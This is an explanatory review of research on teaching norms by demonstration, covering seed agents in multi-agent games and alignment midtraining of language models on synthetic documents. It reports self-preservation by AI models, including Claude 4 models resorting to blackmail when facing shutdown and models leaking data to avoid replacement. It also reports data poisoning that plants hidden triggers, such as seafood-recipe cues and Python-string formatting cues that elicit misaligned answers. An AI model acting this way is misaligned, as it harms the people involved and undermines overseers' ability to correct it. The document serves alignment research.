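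Teams of the model Qwen3-14B cooperated in 24.8% of rounds without a seed, an agent that the researchers had trained on cooperative arguments by a larger model. They cooperated in 62.2% of rounds with one seed and 95.6% with five. In a separate set of runs, the effect of one seed varied by story. It raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in a story about sharing computer chips, but only from 32% to 36% in one about a trade war.

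The seeds seem to have worked mainly by arguing. When Hsing and colleagues let the seeds state their votes but not give reasons, cooperation with one seed fell to 38%. They conclude that cooperation spreads through persuasion, not through the seed's presence or vote. However, teams with four silenced seeds cooperated in only 50% of rounds. Four of five votes is a majority, so the silenced seeds must often have voted to defect. Taking away their arguments evidently also changed their own behaviour, and the test can't separate this from the loss of persuasion. Either way, the result gives little support to the idea that agents become cooperative just by watching a good example.

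The researchers also tried the seeds in Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents must trade sugar and spice in pairs to survive. The most striking figure, a trade success rate of 91.5% against 21.6%, compares a population in which every agent was trained with one in which none was, so it says nothing about influence. To test that, they mixed trained agents into an untrained population and looked at trades between two untrained agents:

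| Share of trained agents | Success over the whole run | Success late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.8% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 34.5% | 9.7% |
| 40% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 38.2% | 55.3% |

When agents talked in pairs, the untrained agents traded much better among themselves only after about half of all the agents had been trained. Hsing and colleagues suggest that untrained agents grow distrustful after early failures unless they meet enough reliable partners first.

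Once teams with three seeds were cooperating in every round, the researchers replaced the seeds with untrained agents, and cooperation fell to 82.5%. That is still high, but the new teams could see the previous round's result, so the remaining agents may have continued a run of good outcomes without adopting a norm.

Bad conduct spread just as well as good conduct. A seed agent trained to argue for defection cut cooperation among agents running another model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, from 62% to 13%. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that successful violations spread quickly among language-model agents, and that initially aligned models can drift out of alignment as they learn from experience. Demonstrators that once set a good example may therefore need to be checked again.

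### Luck in one's community

The philosophical objection to learning norms by watching is that the learner depends on luck. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter. It soon began posting abuse, and Microsoft took it down on the day of its release. A learner of this kind picks up good rules if its community has them, but it would have learned the opposite rules just as firmly in a bad community. Olson calls this epistemic luck and argues that even when such a learner is right, it has a true belief and not knowledge.

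Bad models are a problem for rules like hand-washing, because dirty hands make diners ill whatever the staff think. This doesn't apply to conventions. If people in a place form queues that bend to the left, then that is the right way to queue there.

Designers who know some of the rules can vet the demonstrators by checking who follows those rules, then have the robot learn the remaining rules from the people who do. This assumes that someone who washes her hands also stores the meat properly, which is plausible but not certain. The check may also mislead designers because people behave better during an inspection.

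When the demonstrators are models, reading their output is not enough to tell whether it is safe to learn from. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal to paraphrase ordinary text. They strictly filtered out unfaithful paraphrases, but training on the rest still raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. Using text that contradicted the preference did not prevent this. Examples that are harmless individually can also have a harmful effect together. In the interview with Qureshi, Evans describes a model that was trained on 90 innocent facts about Hitler's life and tastes, no one of which was enough to identify him, and then answered as Hitler. Cloud and colleagues therefore want safety checks to cover where models and training data come from as well as how the models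 behave.

Designers can also ask how well a teacher's good behaviour will transfer to a student. In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler studied more than 400 teacher-student pairs and found that three measurable properties of a teacher's internal representations explained up to 85% of the variation in how well its behaviour transferred. Most of this work concerned image recognition. The findings can help designers choose between teachers already known to be good, but not determine whether a teacher is good.

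### Weighting people and noticing when they disagree

If the robot can't exclude bad demonstrators, it can trust some more than others. Suppose there are two ways to open the kitchen door, and a cook uses the right one with probability r. Seeing her choice multiplies the odds in its favour by

r / (1 − r)

This ratio is 9 for a cook who is right 90% of the time and 1 for a cook who chooses at random. For a cook who is wrong 90% of the time, it is 1/9, so her choice is as informative as the first cook's if the robot knows she is usually wrong. An agent that had recognised the anti-expert could have used its behaviour to rule out spheres.

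The hard part is finding r. If the robot estimates it from how often people agree with each other, it will give the majority extra weight whether or not the majority is right. Suppose seven of ten cooks grab the handle and three use an elbow. Each of the seven agrees with six of the other nine, and each of the three agrees with only two. Weighting the cooks by these numbers raises the handle's share of the vote from 70% to 42/48, or 87.5%. The robot needs outside evidence of who is reliable, such as a few rules its designers are sure of or the results of a hygiene inspection.

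Adding good demonstrators doesn't always reduce the influence of the bad ones either. Evans describes a model trained on normal recipes, except that the ones with seafood contained something poisonous. It generally gave sensible advice, but when asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo. Similarly, if only the night shift skips washing, the robot may learn that the rule doesn't apply at night, and designers who test it during the day will find nothing wrong.

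Disagreement between demonstrators can be a warning that some of them are bad models. A robot that saw some cooks wash and others not could ask the manager which is right. The learner in de Haan and colleagues' work similarly asked its expert what to do in situations where its candidate policies differed, and Shah and colleagues also suggest asking a person in such cases. But some disagreement is legitimate, as when only cashiers may open the till, and a robot that acts only when every candidate rule agrees would ask too often. If it averages over the rules instead, Shah and colleagues point out, the result depends heavily on how plausible it initially thought each rule was.

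Agreement among demonstrators is weaker evidence when they share a source, as with the diners who might all have been nurses from one ward. Cooks who learned from the same manager may all get the same rule wrong, and so may models derived from one teacher. Watching cooks in other kitchens won't help if it's normal there too to work with dirty hands.

### Rules that observation may not change

Olson proposes giving the learner a few moral axioms, such as the worth of a human being, that no observation can overturn. The learner would still record what people around it approve of, because it needs to know the local conventions, but it would treat "what do these people think should be done?" and "what should I do?" as separate questions. His dissertation, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), develops this into a method for inferring a population's norms from what its members say, allowing for ambiguity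 and unreliable speakers, and a moral reasoner that decides which of those norms to adopt.

Olson also proposes a test, based on questions that psychologists use to see whether children distinguish morality from convention. The system first trains on ordinary judgments, then on the same judgments reversed, along with bogus exceptions such as permission to harm people in a coffee shop. Its judgments about harm should stay the same, while its judgments about what to wear to a meeting should change, so it can't pass by copying its data or by ignoring the new training. Training on carefully chosen examples first would not satisfy Olson, because later training could override them. Subliminal learning strengthens this point, since training on even lists of numbers can shift a model's behaviour.

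Somebody has to choose the axioms, and critics can say that the learner then simply obeys its designers instead of its neighbours. Olson replies that very abstract principles depend less on any particular society, but admits that the problem needs more thought.

Abstract principles also leave the robot a lot to learn. A rule against harming people gives it a reason to wash its grippers only if it knows that germs cause illness and that washing removes them. Olson would let it learn such facts from the world and keep only the basic values fixed. But a bad community can also teach it false beliefs. If the canteen staff believe that wiping their hands on an apron is as good as washing, the robot could keep its rule against harm and still prepare the salad with dirty grippers.

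## Training language models on examples of aligned conduct

Developers of language models can invent the demonstrators, whereas the designers of the canteen robot have to rely on whatever staff they find. Developers can generate thousands of conversations in which an assistant behaves well, or thousands of reports and stories in which some other AI does, and train a model on them.

### Reading about others and learning a part

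A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the longest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of web pages, books and code. The training program makes this loss small:

L = −Σ log P(next token | all earlier tokens)

This is the behaviour cloning loss with tokens in place of movements. Later stages often use the same loss on different text. In supervised fine-tuning, the text consists of sample conversations, and the sum usually covers only the assistant's words. In midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, developers train the model on more documents like those in pretraining, but ones they have chosen or generated for a purpose.

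Fine-tuning on conversations trains the model directly, because the sample assistant's lines are the kind it will have to produce. Midtraining on documents about AI is closer to learning by watching others. For example, a news report might describe an AI monitor that found a flaw in some code and told its supervisors. The model learns from the report to predict what such AIs do, but this changes its own conduct only if it treats itself as one of them when a prompt describes it as an AI assistant.

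The character a model takes itself to be playing seems to affect its behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude. They infer that when the model isn't playing Claude, it falls back on pretraining text about AIs, much of which is science fiction.

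Reading also differs from watching people in a canteen because a document can include the AI's reasons, which a camera can't record. The AI in the document is also usually fictional, invented by another language model.

### Documents about aligned and misaligned AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much such reading matters by training models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. In some runs, they added synthetic documents, making up about 1% of the data, in which AIs in high-stakes situations chose either the aligned or the misaligned action. The documents also gave the AI's reasons for not choosing the other action.

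The test consisted of 4,174 dilemmas with two possible actions each. In one dilemma, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers had generated documents from 2,671 of the dilemmas, about 2,800 of each kind per dilemma, and held back the remaining dilemmas. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column shows results from repeating the first test after fine-tuning on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers, with the model prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

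| What the model read about AI | Dilemmas behind the documents | Held-back dilemmas | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Almost nothing (filtered out) | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AIs, added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned AIs, added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned AIs, added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Aligned AIs, added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

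Training on documents about aligned AIs worked much better than training on no documents about AI. The fall from 45% to 9% probably overstates the effect, because the training included thousands of documents about each of those dilemmas. The fall from 40% to 6% on the held-back dilemmas is better evidence, though these were multiple-choice questions about the same kinds of risk. Most of the improvement remained after the later training.

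The documents about misaligned AIs had a less predictable effect. The model trained on them throughout ended up less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary web text (21% against 34%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier to remove in later training. But when the documents came only at the end of training, the harm persisted.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test closer to commercial practice. The researchers started with three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AIs (about 340 million tokens), another on 230,000 about misaligned AIs, and the third on neither. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train all three to reason through mathematics, coding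 and similar problems. They left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the documents' effect.

On the original dilemmas, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, though all three scored much higher than before and the gaps between them were smaller. The copy that had read about aligned AIs and the copy that had read about misaligned AIs did about equally well on five of seven chat-based tests, and each did better on one of the other two. Both did at least as well as the copy that had read about neither. On tests in which the models worked as agents, the three average scores did not differ significantly.

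If reading about villains helps a model as much as reading about heroes, the model is probably not learning by imitating the characters. OpenAI suggests that reading about either may make alignment more prominent, which helps the model learn good behaviour from later training. The researchers add that they tried only one kind of document, and that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

### One set of examples, two explanations

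Other documents focus on the principles behind good conduct. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) start from the claim that demonstrations don't settle how a model should generalise, the same problem the canteen robot has with tables that hold only plates. Before fine-tuning their models, they train them on synthetic documents about a model spec, a developer's description of how a model should behave and why.

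In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of the small model Llama 3.1-8B on the same conversations about cheese, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents saying the assistant had these preferences because it liked affordable things, and the other on documents saying it had them because it liked American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

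There are two ways this could have happened. The documents may have changed what the models learned from the cheese conversations, as intended, or they may have made the models favour cheap or American things directly. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated the two by repeating the experiment with six models and calculating

T(both) − T(documents only) − T(examples only) + T(neither)

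where T measures how strongly a model shows the attitude. Suppose T is 0.4 with neither, 0.5 with the examples alone and 0.6 with the documents alone. If the two effects simply add up, a model that receives both will reach 0.7 and the result will be zero. It is positive only if the documents and examples do more together than they do separately.

The result was clearly positive in six of the twelve combinations of model and attitude, marginally positive in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. For Llama, it was 0.16 for the pro-American attitude, with no clear effect for affordability. Li and colleagues had also found that documents and examples together worked better than documents alone, and they averaged over four training runs, while Baines and colleagues had only one. An explanation can therefore change what a model learns from examples, but it doesn't do so reliably.

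The same method had a large effect on a more serious test. In this test, a model handles a company's email, learns that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. Each fine-tuning conversation was a single question and answer, so the training data looked nothing like the test. The table shows how often the models misbehaved.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
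|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Models trained on documents about the spec also needed only a tenth to a sixtieth as much fine-tuning data to do equally well. With the largest amounts of data, however, Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on written reasoning did as well without the documents, and its misbehaviour was close to zero either way. The spec discussed self-preservation and the fear of being shut down, drawing on Buddhist ideas about impermanence, so the models had been trained on text about the temptation they would face, though not in the setting where they would face it.

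### When a few examples disagree

Real training data will often include some examples that contradict the developer's principles. To study this, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can either follow a charter or hire the cheapest crew. The charter requires a crew to be skilled enough for the voyage, then favours crews that have had fewer voyages that year. The researchers first trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, then on 8,192 sample assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. In new cases where the charter's choice was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

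The researchers then changed 164 of the samples, or 2%, so that the clerk broke the charter by hiring a cheap crew. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change. In the opposite test, the model was trained on samples about clerks who seek profit, and making 2% of them favour the charter cut profit-seeking from 92% to 46%.

The reversal is less strange if the documents work like a prior. Both rules predict 8,028 of the samples equally well, so only the other 164 help to choose between them, and all of these favour the price rule. With the 5% error rate from the laptop example, ten such samples would multiply the odds by 19¹⁰, or about six trillion. A model that followed the documents instead would be going against the best evidence of what its trainers wanted. This won't reassure developers much, since they can't check every example, but it suggests that the quality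 of the later examples matters more than the number of documents.

Conflicting examples also weakened the protection in the email test. When they made up 2% of the fine-tuning data, the misbehaviour rate rose from 6% to 31% in the Qwen2.5-32B model trained on text about the spec. The rate was 65% in the model without that training, so the training still helped.

The models trained with and without the 164 altered samples endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, so asking a model about its principles doesn't reveal the change. Baines and colleagues also replaced the sample assignments with reinforcement learning on cases where both rules gave the same answer. Without written reasoning, a model that had read about the charter then followed it only 8 percentage points more often than one that hadn't, compared with 34 points after fine-tuning. With written reasoning, the model sometimes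 quoted phrases from the charter and then hired the cheap crew.

Anthropic had better results with documents about its constitution, which sets out the character it wants Claude to have. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on these documents persisted through reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, however. OpenAI's later training rewarded correct answers and had no safety component, and in the trading world, hiring the cheapest crew earned as much reward as following the charter. Good conduct learned from documents may last mainly when later training also favours it.

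### Conduct that stays with its cues

Contradictory examples can also have effects that ordinary tests miss. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) reports results for the poisoned seafood recipes that Evans described. When 20% of its training recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

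The cue can be the format of an answer as well as its subject. In another experiment, GPT-4o learned from a mixture of harmless conversations and programming tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. Even with 90% insecure code in the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. But a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when asked to format its answer as a Python string.

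Later training on good examples can reduce such habits without removing them entirely. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest conversations. Its misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost disappeared, but with the formatting cue the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high as without it. That rate is low, but Evans says in Qureshi's interview that misbehaviour in even one case in a thousand could harm many people if a billion use the model.

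Another remedy, inoculation prompting, pairs the bad examples with an instruction that would explain the behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Researchers hope the model will associate the bad behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it. This mostly works when the instruction is absent, but similar wording can bring the bad behaviour back, even if it means the opposite. Some models trained with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" took on the unwanted character when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

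Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's lowered its rate of misaligned answers with the original instruction from 22% to about 12%, and instructions with similar wording no longer had any effect. Including written reasoning in the examples also reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

Good conduct can depend on context in the same way. Nearly all the examples that taught the Claude 4 models to be harmless were chats in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues report that this had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with. But when a Claude 4 model could send emails and learned that an engineer planned to shut it down, it sometimes resorted to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether some part of the training had rewarded such behaviour, but more of the usual training reduced it, so they attribute the behaviour to situations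 missing from the examples.

### How broad the examples should be

As with the canteen robot, the obvious remedy is a broader set of examples. Its advocates distinguish between variety in the decisions and variety in the surroundings. If a network learns to recognise forks from photographs of forks with three to five tines, it may fail on a fork with two, however many angles and kinds of lighting the photographs covered. Similarly, a million polite refusals in chats may not teach a model what to do when it could escape human control. Advocates propose generating many scenarios about such decisions, setting them in varied surroundings, and adding a small proportion of them to the ordinary training data.

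Even variety that seems irrelevant can help. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more elaborate instructions to chats containing harmful requests. The requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use for them, but the model then improved somewhat faster on tests where it worked as an agent.

The proposal also has risks, which its advocates acknowledge. A model may recognise unusual, high-stakes scenarios as training or tests and learn to behave well only in them. Some critics think this happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios similar to its blackmail test. The model's blackmail rate on that test was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not learned from those scenarios. This shows that the good behaviour generalised poorly, but not that the model recognised the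 tests.

The examples can also conflict with the rest of the training. If developers reward a model for gaining power and then add scenarios in which the model concludes that it would never seek power, a model that reasons well may decide that the added scenarios are wrong. Developers also have difficulty knowing in advance which differences matter. For example, few developers would have thought to ask questions about the sea when testing a model that gives good recipes for meat.

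Reinforcement learning can sometimes produce broad improvements from a narrow range of situations. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI had a model write its own answers in realistic conversations about subjects such as health, law and engineering, without showing it how an aligned assistant behaves. They rewarded the answers according to criteria written for each conversation. The criteria covered 15 traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction. These conversations made up 5% of the training data for this stage, and a comparison model received ordinary data in their place.

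The rewarded model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the decline was significant on three. When the researchers restricted the special conversations to health, the model still improved on 17 tests outside health, including tests for cheating on programming tasks. They didn't compare rewards with demonstrations of the same traits, so we can't tell from the study which is better. It does show that an observer who learns only by watching doesn't find out how good its own attempts are.

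Evans expects models to generalize from narrow examples of good conduct in a similar way. But he points out that almost any kind of bad conduct is a failure, while developers want a specific kind of good conduct, which Anthropic's constitution describes in about 100 pages. A model that becomes generally nicer may still get many of those details wrong.

It is also difficult to predict what will spread. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained separate copies of four models on 49 values taken from Anthropic's constitution, one value per copy. They then measured how each copy's behaviour changed on all 66 values in their set. To measure the effect of training on value v₁ on behaviour that concerns v₂, they used

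G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and (a′ − a) / a otherwise

Here a is how well the original model's actions agree with v₂, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a′ is the same for the trained copy. If a is 0.6 and a′ is 0.8, G is 0.5, because the training has closed half the gap between 0.6 and 1.

The similarity between descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would affect the other (a correlation of 0.05). The similarity between a model's internal activity when it applied each value in particular situations was a better predictor (0.45). This correlation is still modest, but it suggests that developers should compare values by the conduct they lead to rather than by their wording.

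### Examples, rules or reasons

An example of good conduct usually contains an action that follows a rule, and sometimes a reason for it, so it is hard to tell which of these a model learns from. Kutasov and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of actions with reasons. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant could have advanced its goal by acting unethically but didn't. Although these scenarios resembled the test, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated transcripts with extra instructions, such as to be honest and to defer to people on important decisions, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant acted just as well in these transcripts but explained its reasons more. Training on the best set of these transcripts reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

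A much smaller set of conversations did at least as well without showing the assistant in a dilemma. Instead, a user was tempted to break a rule or avoid supervision, and the assistant gave advice. Most of the benefit depended on one step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Misbehaviour was 19% without that step and 1% with it. The rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways, so this comparison doesn't show exactly why it helped.

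Li and colleagues wrote a spec with five rules and two longer versions of it. One explained the values behind the rules, and the other split the rules into many detailed ones. The two longer versions were the same length, which made them easier to compare. Both led to better behaviour than the five rules alone. The researchers also counted how often a model twisted a safety rule to justify harming someone. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the five rules alone, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. Qwen3-32B did it less often, but the order was the same (6%, 2% and 0%).

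In the trading world, reading about a rule made models more likely to follow it even when they saw no conversation that applied it. The charter had seven clauses, but the sample assignments demonstrated only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had read about them and 19% if it hadn't. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Some of the documents contained worked cases that applied these two clauses. When Baines and colleagues replaced those cases with general descriptions of the same length, the benefit of reading shrank in both models. In a second test, with an invented programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less and less as they practised the others.

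Fictional stories are an intermediate case because they contain both actions and reasons. Tice and colleagues found stories about virtuous AIs far less effective than documents about the dilemmas in their test. Anthropic found that adding stories that narrated the characters' reasoning and emotions to other documents reduced misbehaviour further. A large set of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The two findings are compatible because stories can help and still be less effective than documents about the test dilemmas.

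The type of rule probably explains much of the difference between the results on blackmail and on the charter. Somebody who understands why blackmail is wrong can work out that leaking secrets to keep a job is also wrong, and a language model has read a great deal about both. But a principle of fairness doesn't imply the charter's rule that the crew with the lower registry number wins a tie.
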